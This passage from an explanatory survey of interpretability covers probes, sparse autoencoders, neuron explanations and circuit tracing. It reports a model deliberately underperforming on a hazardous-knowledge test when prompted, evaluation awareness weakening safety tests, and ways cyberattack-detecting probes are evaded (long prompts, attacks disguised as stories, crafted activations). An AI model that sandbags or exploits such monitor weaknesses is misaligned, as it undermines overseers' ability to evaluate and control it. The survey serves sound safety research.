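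In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of removal into a general test and applied it to the language model BERT, for example to check whether BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words. They found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the property mattered to the task, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to what a model relies on.

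The effect of removing a direction from a real model can be hard to interpret. The direction may also carry other information, so a drop in performance may not come from losing the concept. The model may also have the same information elsewhere. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found more than 800 directions at right angles to each other, each of which made a model write code. Removing one of them might change very little even if the model used all of them.

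Some of the best evidence that a network uses the information probes find in it comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Li and colleagues studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The lists didn't include the position on the board, but nonlinear probes could recover it from the activations. The probes might have worked out the position themselves, so Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board that differed in a single square, which changed which moves would be legal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews these experiments, reports that the network's predictions then fitted the new board rather than the old one.

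A follow-up by Nanda and colleagues, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), did the same with linear probes. For each of the 64 squares, a probe has three directions, which stand for "mine", "yours" and "empty". Here "mine" means that the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. To edit a square, the researchers simply added a multiple of one direction to the representation at each layer:

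x′ = x + αp,

where p is the direction and α sets the size of the change. These simpler edits also changed the moves to fit the new board.

The linear probes worked only with these labels, not with "black" and "white". This is probably because a piece is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. That has the same form as the problem with A and B, so a linear readout can't solve it. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that information is absent, because the person who trained it may have described the concept differently from how the network represents it.

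The Othello edits are convincing because the researchers predicted which new moves should appear, not just that the output would change. But the network was small, and Othello has a fixed board and known rules. It is often much less clear what a probe has found in a large language model.

Nguyen and colleagues studied evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, safety tests become less informative. Asking the model whether it is being tested gives it a hint, so they looked for the distinction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. To build each probe, they averaged the activations for each of two groups of examples and subtracted one average from the other. In the legal example, this would give (3, 2) − (2, 3) = (1, −1), the same direction as before. They made probes from six datasets at each of the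 model's 80 layers and kept the best one for each dataset.

The probe that Nguyen and colleagues chose for further work had an AUROC of 0.816 on a benchmark of test and deployment prompts. Random directions reached 0.517, a classifier based only on prompt length 0.584, and one that counted special characters 0.598, so the probe was clearly detecting more than length or punctuation. The 0.816 may be a little high, because they chose the layer using the same benchmark.

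It is less clear that the probe detects awareness of being tested. The prompts it classified as tests tended to have more structure and formatting, and it also responded to real users' mathematics questions that resembled a benchmark. It may detect text that looks like a test, whether or not the model infers that it is being tested.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to change the model's answers using the probes' directions. The model normally answered 58.6% of 1,000 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when a prompt told it to underperform. If a belief that it was being tested had helped cause the drop, shifting its activations toward "deployment" might have reversed it. Adding multiples of the probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Directions that a sparse autoencoder found without labels recovered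 up to 25%, and a sentence about deployment at the end of the prompt recovered 83%. The probes' directions therefore gave almost no control over the answers, but this doesn't prove that the model ignores them, because Nguyen and colleagues tried only four strengths and one task.

### Probes as monitors

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe reads. A company that wants to catch people misusing its model only needs the activations to contain a signal that reliably accompanies misuse. Running a probe also takes very little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway.

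Researchers have built monitors of this kind to detect high-stakes interactions (McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) and deceptive intent (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) cite both studies and write that such probes often work earlier and more efficiently than classifiers that read text. Their own probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

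In their simplest probe, each token gets a linear score and the probe averages the scores:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the representation of token j and n is the number of tokens. This works for short prompts but fails when someone puts an attack into a very long one. For example, if 200 tokens of an attack score 5 each and 899,800 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each, the average is about −1, and the attack has almost no effect. Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch it. But with 900,000 tokens, there is also a good chance that a harmless one gets a high score by accident.

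Kramár and colleagues tested both approaches and several compromises. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. An attention probe also takes weighted averages, with weights that depend on the activations, but over the whole prompt. They trained all the probes in this table only on short prompts and short conversations, and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read and classified each prompt.

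| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 8.35% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
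| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tried, but in their results the best probe trained only on short data has an error of 2.50%, higher than the 2.04% for the language model Flash. They also warn that the error bars are wide.

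The linear probe missed one short attack in seven and nearly every long one, so its results on short prompts did not predict its results on long ones. Training on long prompts also solved this problem, with an error of 2.38%, but made training 22 times as expensive. Other changes in the input still caused errors. The selected probe missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, compared with 20.65% for Flash. Nguyen and colleagues also cite Bailey and colleagues, who report that attackers found activation patterns that evaded safety probes while the model still produced the same harmful output.

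Even a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, then in a million prompts the probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts. Only about one alarm in 80 would be real.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model. They accept the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and send the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, and it could have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. This is useful for a company with millions of users, but it doesn't explain how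 Gemini handles these prompts.

### Moving a probe to another model

A probe normally works only on the model it was trained on. Two models may both distinguish harmful from harmless text but do so along different directions, and their layers may have different sizes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that a standard probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed no better than chance, although the two models have the same number of layers and of activations per layer.

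Bakker and Louizos get around this by describing each text through its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, which they call anchors. They run both models on the same 300 or 600 anchors. For a new text with representation h and an anchor with representation aᵢ, they compute the angle between the two:

rᵢ = arccos(h·aᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖aᵢ‖)).

The probe takes the angles r₁, r₂ and so on as input instead of the activations. If one model's space were a rotated copy of the other's, every angle would be the same in both, and the probe would work unchanged. Real models differ in more complicated ways, so Bakker and Louizos had to test how well the probe transfers. They joined the activations from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another.

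On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance in each group of tasks. One task was to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, whether the answer would be correct. Anchored probes trained and tested on the same model reached an AUROC of 0.818. Transferred probes reached 0.780, about the same as standard probes trained on the new model. For detecting unsafe answers to the BeaverTails prompts, transfer lowered the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.864. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured how many cases the probes caught with false alarms limited to 10%, a measure closer to what a monitor needs.

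Transfer can also fail. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.524, close to guessing. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 0.785, so the information was present, but the transferred probe didn't detect it. Probes for trivia questions did transfer well to the same model. Bakker and Louizos could tell the failed transfer from the successful one only because they had labels for the new model. A company that transfers a probe to avoid collecting labels would still need some labels to check that the probe works.

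### Labels after training

Every probe here learns from labels supplied by people or by another model. The part-of-speech probes learned from about 950,000 labeled words. Cybersecurity experts selected and labeled the short attacks for the Gemini probes. In the BeaverTails experiment, the safety model Llama Guard 3 labeled answers as safe or unsafe. A probe trained on those labels learns to reproduce them, including the mistakes.

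This is much the same knowledge that Simard and colleagues wanted to build into models, but here it goes into the probe. The large model stays monolithic, and nothing makes it use the concept as the concept's name suggests. In a concept bottleneck, by contrast, the teacher supplies the labels during training.

A probe also predicts only the labels it was trained on. A probe that estimates the probability that a prompt is a cyberattack doesn't show which part of the prompt mattered or what the model will do with it. A probe also can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. A company that trains a probe only on cyberattacks has no reason to expect it to recognise requests for help with chemical weapons. Someone would have to collect and label examples of those too.

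## Can a large trained model be taken apart, and does size make that harder?

A probe can find only what somebody has labeled, so researchers also study models without choosing the concepts first. They divide a network into small parts, which may be single units (usually called neurons) or directions that a second network has picked out. They then find out when each part is active, and only after that do they use human knowledge to try to name it.

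### Explaining neurons one at a time

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, too many for anyone to study by hand. In 2023, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI used automated tools to try to explain them. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in Hindustan Times, reports that Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons, or about 5,200. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, this result strengthened the belief that models represent unrelated ideas in the same neuron. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

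A common way to check an explanation automatically is to ask someone, or another language model, to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and then to compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual values. A perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Text | Actual activation | Prediction from "the letters iy" | Prediction from "do-it-yourself work" |
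|---|---|---|---|
| diy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| do it yourself | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Sunday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first explanation scores 0.70 and the second 0.99 for the same neuron, so a low score may mean that the neuron mixes several things or that nobody has found the right description yet.

A researcher can also give a neuron several descriptions instead of looking for one better one. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of language model agents to break a neuron's behavior into single conditions, each of which a test could disprove. A clustering algorithm then groups similar conditions, and the system explains each group separately. One neuron might have a group for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Without its final refinement step, the system found an average of about five groups per neuron at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B.

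That average depends on how finely the algorithm divides the conditions. A neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could have three meanings or one meaning with two extensions. Most of the recent disagreement about whether neurons are readable is over how to count such cases.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons.

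Cammarata's main example is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, he and his co-authors presented it as a textbook case of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata said he noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. He also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by different kinds of object, such as dogs and cars.

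Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay, *I Can See Everything*, quotes it at length. Cammarata calls the process behind such neurons recursive generalization. A neuron first learns one pattern, then learns similar ones as training continues. One language neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last patterns would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

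This differs from superposition, in which a network puts unrelated features together because they are rarely active at the same time. Cammarata helped propose both explanations and now thinks recursive generalization accounts for most of the apparent mixing. He blames much of the rest on poor tools, poor descriptions and models that learned badly. For instance, he found a neuron in a recent language model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some web addresses in Base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits) and to some Bengali text. He thought the mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, which contained "pr" words, and translated the Bengali, which was also connected to "pr".

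He also gives some preliminary figures for language models:

| Model | Year of the work | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | 500 random neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | neuron poles | about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

A pole is presumably one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron's value can move. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and promises details in a companion paper.

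### What the figures say about size

GPT-2 XL appears twice in the table, at 1.7% and at 70%. The rise can't come from the model's size, which is the same both times, or from sampling error, which is only about four percentage points for a sample of 500. It must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both. Any comparison between models of different sizes is therefore unreliable unless the same people examined both with the same tools and standard.

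Qwen3-32B has about twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, and a larger share of it seems readable. Cammarata expects this because he thinks larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He describes one that responds to the feeling of being proved right when something cheap outperforms its expensive rival. A small model would have too few neurons to devote one to that feeling, and might have to represent it with a broader neuron that is harder to describe.

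But the two models also differ in age, design and training data, so size may not be the cause. The 70% is a share of neurons and the 90% is a share of poles, which makes the second standard easier to meet. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative has two jobs but would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have two clean poles. Mowshowitz warns that nobody has shown a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%.

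Narrower neurons also don't make the whole model quicker to explain. If a larger model has ten times as many neurons and each takes half as long to explain, the whole model takes five times as long. Cammarata answers that AI systems can do most of the work and that each explanation makes the next one easier. He compares this to a crossword, where each word filled in limits what the others can be. If a neuron is labelled as detecting "diy", the neurons that feed into it should detect things that help to recognise "diy", so a wrong label should eventually conflict with the labels of neighbouring neurons. He suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the part one cares about. This is plausible, but he says it is highly speculative that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs.

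### How the essay has fared

The most enthusiastic reactions came from people who don't work on interpretability. An anonymous OpenAI employee wrote that the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. One observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed interpretability researchers calling it "fine". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

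Nanda's complaint about definitions is hard to dismiss, because almost any group of things has something in common. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to the essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, then points out that Italy produces all of them. The example shows that a list can look random until someone finds what its items share, but also how easily a clever person, or a language model with plenty of time, could invent a connection for a list that really is random.

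New cases can distinguish the two. If the Italian neuron really detects Italian things, it should respond to Italian typewriters and ignore Japanese sports cars. The V-shape explanation does fairly well by this standard. The neuron responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, which are neither cats nor cars, and Hindustan Times reports that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Anyone publishing such a test would also have to report how many predictions failed, and for how many neurons they tried several descriptions before finding one that worked.

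On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. This makes the disagreement smaller than it first seemed. The neuron still can't show whether the network was shown a cat, since a car would activate it too. It may be readable without matching any concept a teacher would have thought to supply.

Before the essay, a comment on the forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* made a similar point about unfamiliar concepts. It imagines someone who doesn't know what entropy is and studies a unit that tracks it. The unit goes up when a gas gets warmer, so they call it a temperature detector. Then they see it go up when two different gases mix. Without the concept of entropy, they conclude that the unit must be polysemantic, even though it has a single meaning.

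Gong, Lai and colleagues offer some independent support in *Signal in the Noise*. They report that language models don't mix meanings at random, and that the same odd mixtures appear in models with different architectures and training. Arbitrary packing wouldn't repeatedly produce the same combinations. But they describe the associations behind these mixtures as stable and not fully intelligible, which is less encouraging than Cammarata's account.

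Other evidence suggests that single neurons aren't always the right parts to examine. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) studied the early layers of the same vision model, where some curves seemed to have no detector. Gorton found detectors for these curves that weren't apparent from individual neurons, and also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. A complete list of the neurons' meanings could therefore leave out features that the network represents only by a combination of neurons.

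Giving each neuron exactly one meaning wouldn't get rid of superposition either. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons read from and write to a shared vector with only 1,600 numbers for each token, so most of them would still have to write in directions that overlap with others, like the three features that share two units in the triangle described earlier. Cammarata's evidence is more about what activates a neuron than about whether the signals that neurons send each other stay separate.

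He has become less interested in what activates a neuron. He now thinks of neurons as control flow, the part of a computer program that decides which steps run next, and says it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. A label such as "V shape" describes the inputs that activate the neuron, but finding out what the rest of the network does with it requires an intervention, which means changing the neuron's value.

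The essay is still a working hypothesis, as Cammarata also describes it. Head Topics quotes academics in South Africa who note that it hasn't been peer reviewed, and the companion paper with the language model experiments has yet to appear. Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Sparse autoencoders

If several features share the same neurons, a researcher can try to separate them instead of explaining the neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a representation h, it computes

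f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is one direction in the dictionary, and the list f says how much of each direction to use. The dictionary usually has many more entries than h has dimensions. Training tries to minimise the average of

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over a large number of representations. The squared distance rewards an accurate copy of h. The sum is a penalty for using the dictionary, which pushes most entries of f to zero, and the number λ sets how strong this push is. The columns of W_d must have a fixed length, such as 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making f very small and the columns very long.

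The triangle from earlier shows why this might recover the right features. The network stores three features in two units, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose only one feature is active at a time, with value 1. A dictionary with these three directions can copy every representation exactly, and the values in f always add up to 1. A dictionary with the units' directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), can also copy every representation exactly, but the second and third features each need 0.5 of one direction and 0.87 of another, which adds up to 1.37. Averaged over the three features, the penalty is about 1.24λ with the units' directions and λ with the true ones, so training favors the true ones.

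The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate a feature's value. If h = (1, 0) and the autoencoder uses an amount a of the correct direction, the loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9 for a feature whose value is 1.

A more serious problem arises when features often occur together. If the first two features are both active, h = (0.5, 0.87). With the true dictionary, the values in f add up to 2, but a fourth entry pointing along h would reduce the sum to 1. So if the two features stood for "legal text" and "German", and the training texts included many German contracts, the autoencoder might learn a separate entry for German legal text even if the model had no such feature. The dictionary depends on its size, on λ and on the choice of texts, all of which the researcher controls, so the researcher can't tell from the number of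 entries how many features the model has.

The loss doesn't include the model's output either, so a direction can help reconstruct the representation even if the model ignores that direction. Like a probe, a sparse autoencoder shows that information is present, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

### From one layer to Claude

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model in commercial use. The company identified millions of features in one of the model's layers, according to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026).

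One of these features was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased its value, Claude began to mention the bridge in unrelated answers, and it stopped when they reversed the change. This intervention is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it showed that the feature can influence what Claude writes, in a way that fits the feature's name.

The experiment didn't show that the feature accounts for everything Claude does with the bridge. Claude may also represent the bridge along other directions, and setting the feature far above its normal range may cause effects it doesn't have in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that a map of representations doesn't explain all the model's calculations, and that the work didn't by itself make the model safer.

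Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on Claude, a large commercial model, and find features that people can name, as they did with a one-layer model. But they had to look for millions of features, and they searched only one layer of Claude.

It is harder to tell how much of a dictionary reflects what the model has learned. Text has many properties that each appear only rarely, and a network with random weights may preserve much of this structure, so a sparse autoencoder might find nameable directions even in an untrained network. Some features of trained models clearly come from learning, but the usual summary scores often can't separate them from features that would have appeared without training. Researchers therefore need a control like the one described earlier for probes, which compared ELMo with a copy that had random weights.

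Simple methods also compete seriously with sparse autoencoders at steering, in which researchers change a model's activations to push its output toward a concept. The title of one paper, *AxBench*, states that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at this. The title of a later paper, written in response, states that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. The exchange became well enough known that an adviser to two of the AxBench researchers wrote a song about it, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), with a verse criticizing each side.

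The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on evaluation awareness also had mixed results. Directions from a sparse autoencoder worked better than the probes' directions but far worse than adding a sentence to the prompt, which requires no access to the model's activations.

### From features to steps

Even a perfect dictionary of features shows only which features are active. The blogger Sean Goedecke compares this to a brain scan that shows someone is thinking about cars but not what they are thinking about them. He uses the comparison to explain why researchers went on to study how features in one layer affect features in the next.

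In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for taking a trained model apart. The first step is to build a replacement model, in which a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time, replaces the neurons. This extends the idea of a sparse autoencoder from one representation to the whole network. The researchers then run a prompt through the replacement model and draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributed to later ones and to the output.

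In the simplest case, where one feature acts on another through a fixed weight, the contribution is

contribution of i to j = aᵢ × vᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature and vᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to the later one. Suppose that a feature for words that rhyme with "grab it" has an activation of 2 and is connected to a feature for "rabbit" with strength 0.5. It contributes 1. A feature for carrots with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.3 contributes 0.9. A hundred other features might contribute 0.01 each, or 1 in total. To keep the graph readable, a researcher would probably leave out all hundred, although together they matter as much as the rhyme.

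*How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, an article in TIME, describes an example from Anthropic's own research. The researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line that ended in "like a starving rabbit". They found that features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active at the break between the two lines, before Claude had written any of the second one. They had expected it to choose one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

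This is a surprising finding about how a large model works, and it didn't require anyone to label "rhyme planning" in advance. A probe could have found "rabbit" at the line break only if someone had thought to look for it there. Researchers could check whether the feature matters by suppressing it at the line break and seeing whether Claude ends the line with a different word.

However, a graph describes a replacement for Claude that isn't identical to it. The explanation omits whatever the dictionary fails to copy, and the named features alone don't show how important that was. The graph also covers only one prompt. Another couplet might involve different features, so it would need its own graph, and someone would have to work out what the graphs had in common before claiming to know how Claude writes poetry. Adolfi and colleagues likewise proved that a circuit that works for one input is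 much easier to find than one that works for all inputs.

### Some behaviors or the whole model

People use "interpreted" for several of these achievements. Cammarata applies it to a neuron whose activity fits one description. Anthropic's graphs explain some of the steps between a prompt and an answer. Neither is an account of the whole model, which would let someone predict its behavior in untested situations.

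Nanda's other objection to the essay is about this difference. He worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and far more combinations of three or more. Most of these probably do nothing interesting, but a list of what each neuron responds to doesn't show which are the exceptions.

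The neurons that nobody understands could also matter. In a model with a million neuron poles, 3% is 30,000, and these may not be a random selection. The hardest neurons to describe may be hard because they do something unfamiliar, and those would especially interest a safety researcher. Cammarata seems to share part of this concern. He thinks "deception" is a useful starting point, but that the parts of a model that contribute to deceptive behavior probably have a finer structure that nobody will know without looking.

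A much stricter test measures how well a model works when human explanations replace part of it. For example, researchers could replace each feature's real activation with the value predicted from its written description, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. They could then estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to that lower standard. If it would take a tenth of the compute used to train the original model, the explanations recover 10% of the training compute.

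This standard is strict because the last improvements in a language model take the most compute. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the compute used in training. If the explanations raise the loss by 10%, they recover only about 15% of the compute, since 1.1²⁰ is about 6.7. A contributor to the forum discussion *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition* estimates that human-written explanations of sparse autoencoder features recover about 0% of the compute. The contributor still thinks that people can often learn specific, interesting things from these features, but each is a tiny part of what the model does.

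The estimate is informal and predates Cammarata's essay, but it still explains how the same research can look both successful and incomplete. A researcher can find the Golden Gate Bridge feature, change it and get the predicted effect, while almost everything else that makes Claude good at predicting text remains unexplained.

None of this evidence shows that the individual parts of a larger model are harder to read. Cammarata's figures are weak evidence that they are easier to read, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that its measures of interpretability improve with more compute in models trained with named concepts. But a larger model has more parts, which can combine in more ways, so explaining some of its behaviors falls further short of explaining the whole model.

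Cammarata's labels would suit the strict test. If 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B really have one main job, someone could predict their activations from the labels, replace the real values with the predictions, and measure how well the model still works. The result would depend on how much of the model's ability comes from the main jobs and how much from the small offshoots that the labels leave out.

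## Are models clearer when people write the features?

Cammarata and the researchers who train sparse autoencoders let a network learn its features and then try to name them. Simard and colleagues instead want a person to write the features, each with a known meaning, and a learning algorithm to work out only how to combine them.

### The teaching loop

Simard and colleagues compare teaching a model to debugging a program. The teacher has a large stock of unlabeled examples and a model trained on the few she has labeled. She looks for an example that the model gets wrong, labels it, adds it to the training set and retrains the model. If the model now gets every training example right, it only needed more data, so she looks for another error. If it still gets one wrong, she checks the label. If the label is correct, the model lacks a feature to distinguish this example from the others, which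 Simard and colleagues call feature blindness. The teacher can then add or edit a feature, split off part of the concept as a separate concept, or change the declared relations between concepts.

Suppose a classifier for gardening pages has one feature, the number of plant names on a page. It will confuse a guide to growing roses with the website of a botanical garden. The teacher has to decide whether botanical gardens count as gardening. If they don't, she could add a feature that counts phrases such as "tickets" and "opening hours". She could also make botanical gardens a sub-concept with its own classifier, as described earlier. The sub-concept takes more labels, but she can later change her mind about whether botanical gardens count without relabeling any pages.

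The loop works only if the teacher can find the model's errors, and Simard and colleagues leave open how to do this well. They expect random samples to miss rare cases and suggest searching for them instead. For example, someone building a recipe classifier might search for "source of proteins" and find recipes for insects. They also leave open when a model is good enough, suggesting only that the teacher pause when she reaches a limit on time or cost.

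### Why one extra feature can be enough

A teacher can help a model detect when exactly one of A and B is 1. Logistic regression, like the linear probes described earlier, answers "yes" if the score aA + bB + c is positive. To be right when only A or only B is 1, it needs a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, so a + b + 2c must be positive. To be right when neither or both are 1, it needs c ≤ 0 and a + b + c ≤ 0, so a + b + 2c cannot be positive. No weights satisfy both conditions.

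The teacher can get around this by adding the feature "A and B":

| A | B | A and B | A + B − 2(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a constant of −0.5, the score is positive in the two middle rows and negative in the others. Logistic regression can also learn the new feature from A and B, for instance with the score A + B − 1.5, so the teacher could train a separate small model to compute it.

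A person can now read every weight: 1 for A, 1 for B and −2 for both together. But no weight gives the full effect of its input. The weight on A is positive, yet when B is already 1, changing A from 0 to 1 lowers the score by 1, because it also turns on "A and B", which has a weight of −2.

### Teaching with lists of words

Before the 2017 paper, an overlapping group had tried this kind of teaching on real web pages. Jandot, Simard and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Semantic Featuring for Text Classification*, built one classifier for pages about health and another for pages about music. Their features were dictionaries, which are short lists of related words such as "piano", "guitar", "sax" and "bass". If N words on a page match a dictionary, the feature's value is

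F = log(1 + N),

so one match gives 0.69 and nine give 2.3. When the model was blind to a difference, they tried to add a whole class of words, such as musical instruments, instead of only the word that had caused the error.

A dictionary of months also matches the "may" in "may or may not". Jandot and colleagues therefore made a second version, the smoothed dictionary, which uses the surrounding words to estimate whether a word belongs to the list. It can ignore such false matches and count words that aren't on the list but appear in similar contexts. They trained the models that make these estimates on a large collection of unlabeled text.

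For comparison, Jandot and colleagues used a bag-of-words model, which gives each word in the vocabulary its own weight and ignores word order. All the models used logistic regression and the same 300 labeled pages for each task. They were tested on about 141,000 other pages.

| Features | Health: AUROC | Health: accuracy | Music: AUROC | Music: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.933 | 97.5% | 0.953 | 97.7% |
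| Dictionaries | 0.864 | 96.5% | 0.941 | 97.2% |
| Smoothed dictionaries | 0.951 | 97.3% | 0.967 | 97.4% |

The accuracies are hard to interpret because a model that always predicted "no" would reach 95.7%. The smoothed dictionaries had a slightly higher AUROC than the bag of words, even though the researchers chose the training pages to suit the bag-of-words model.

The dictionary models are also far smaller, with about 25 weights each, while the bag-of-words models still used almost 7,000 words after compression. But the plain dictionaries, whose matches anyone can check against a list, did worst on both tasks. The smoothed dictionaries did better by adding a learned model of context, which makes their matches harder to predict. In one example, the "may" in "may 13" on a blog page had only a 0.0024 probability of being a month, barely above the 0.0018 for a "may" in "may or may not". Some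 of the improvement came from the unlabeled text rather than the teacher's knowledge.

Jandot and colleagues argue that their features are interpretable because there are few of them and a teacher expressed them directly. They didn't test this with users, and list it as a question for later work. The experiment therefore shows that a much smaller model with named features can have competitive accuracy, but not that people understand it better.

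*A Base Camp for Scaling AI* (Burges, Hart and colleagues, 2016) describes a related Microsoft project that relied even more on what people could write down. A teacher wrote language patterns to detect when someone talking to the assistant Cortana wanted to buy something, and a database of word meanings helped the patterns apply to new wording. Burges, Hart and colleagues report that the model performed comparably to a standard machine learning service on about a thousand labeled utterances, though it fits on one page and a person can edit it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one narrow task.

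### Do people understand the model better?

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, did measure understanding. In explanatory debugging, the system shows a user why it made a prediction, and the user corrects the explanation instead of only the answer. Their program sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball, and started with only ten labeled messages. It used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence for one folder or the other. It estimates how likely a word is in a folder as

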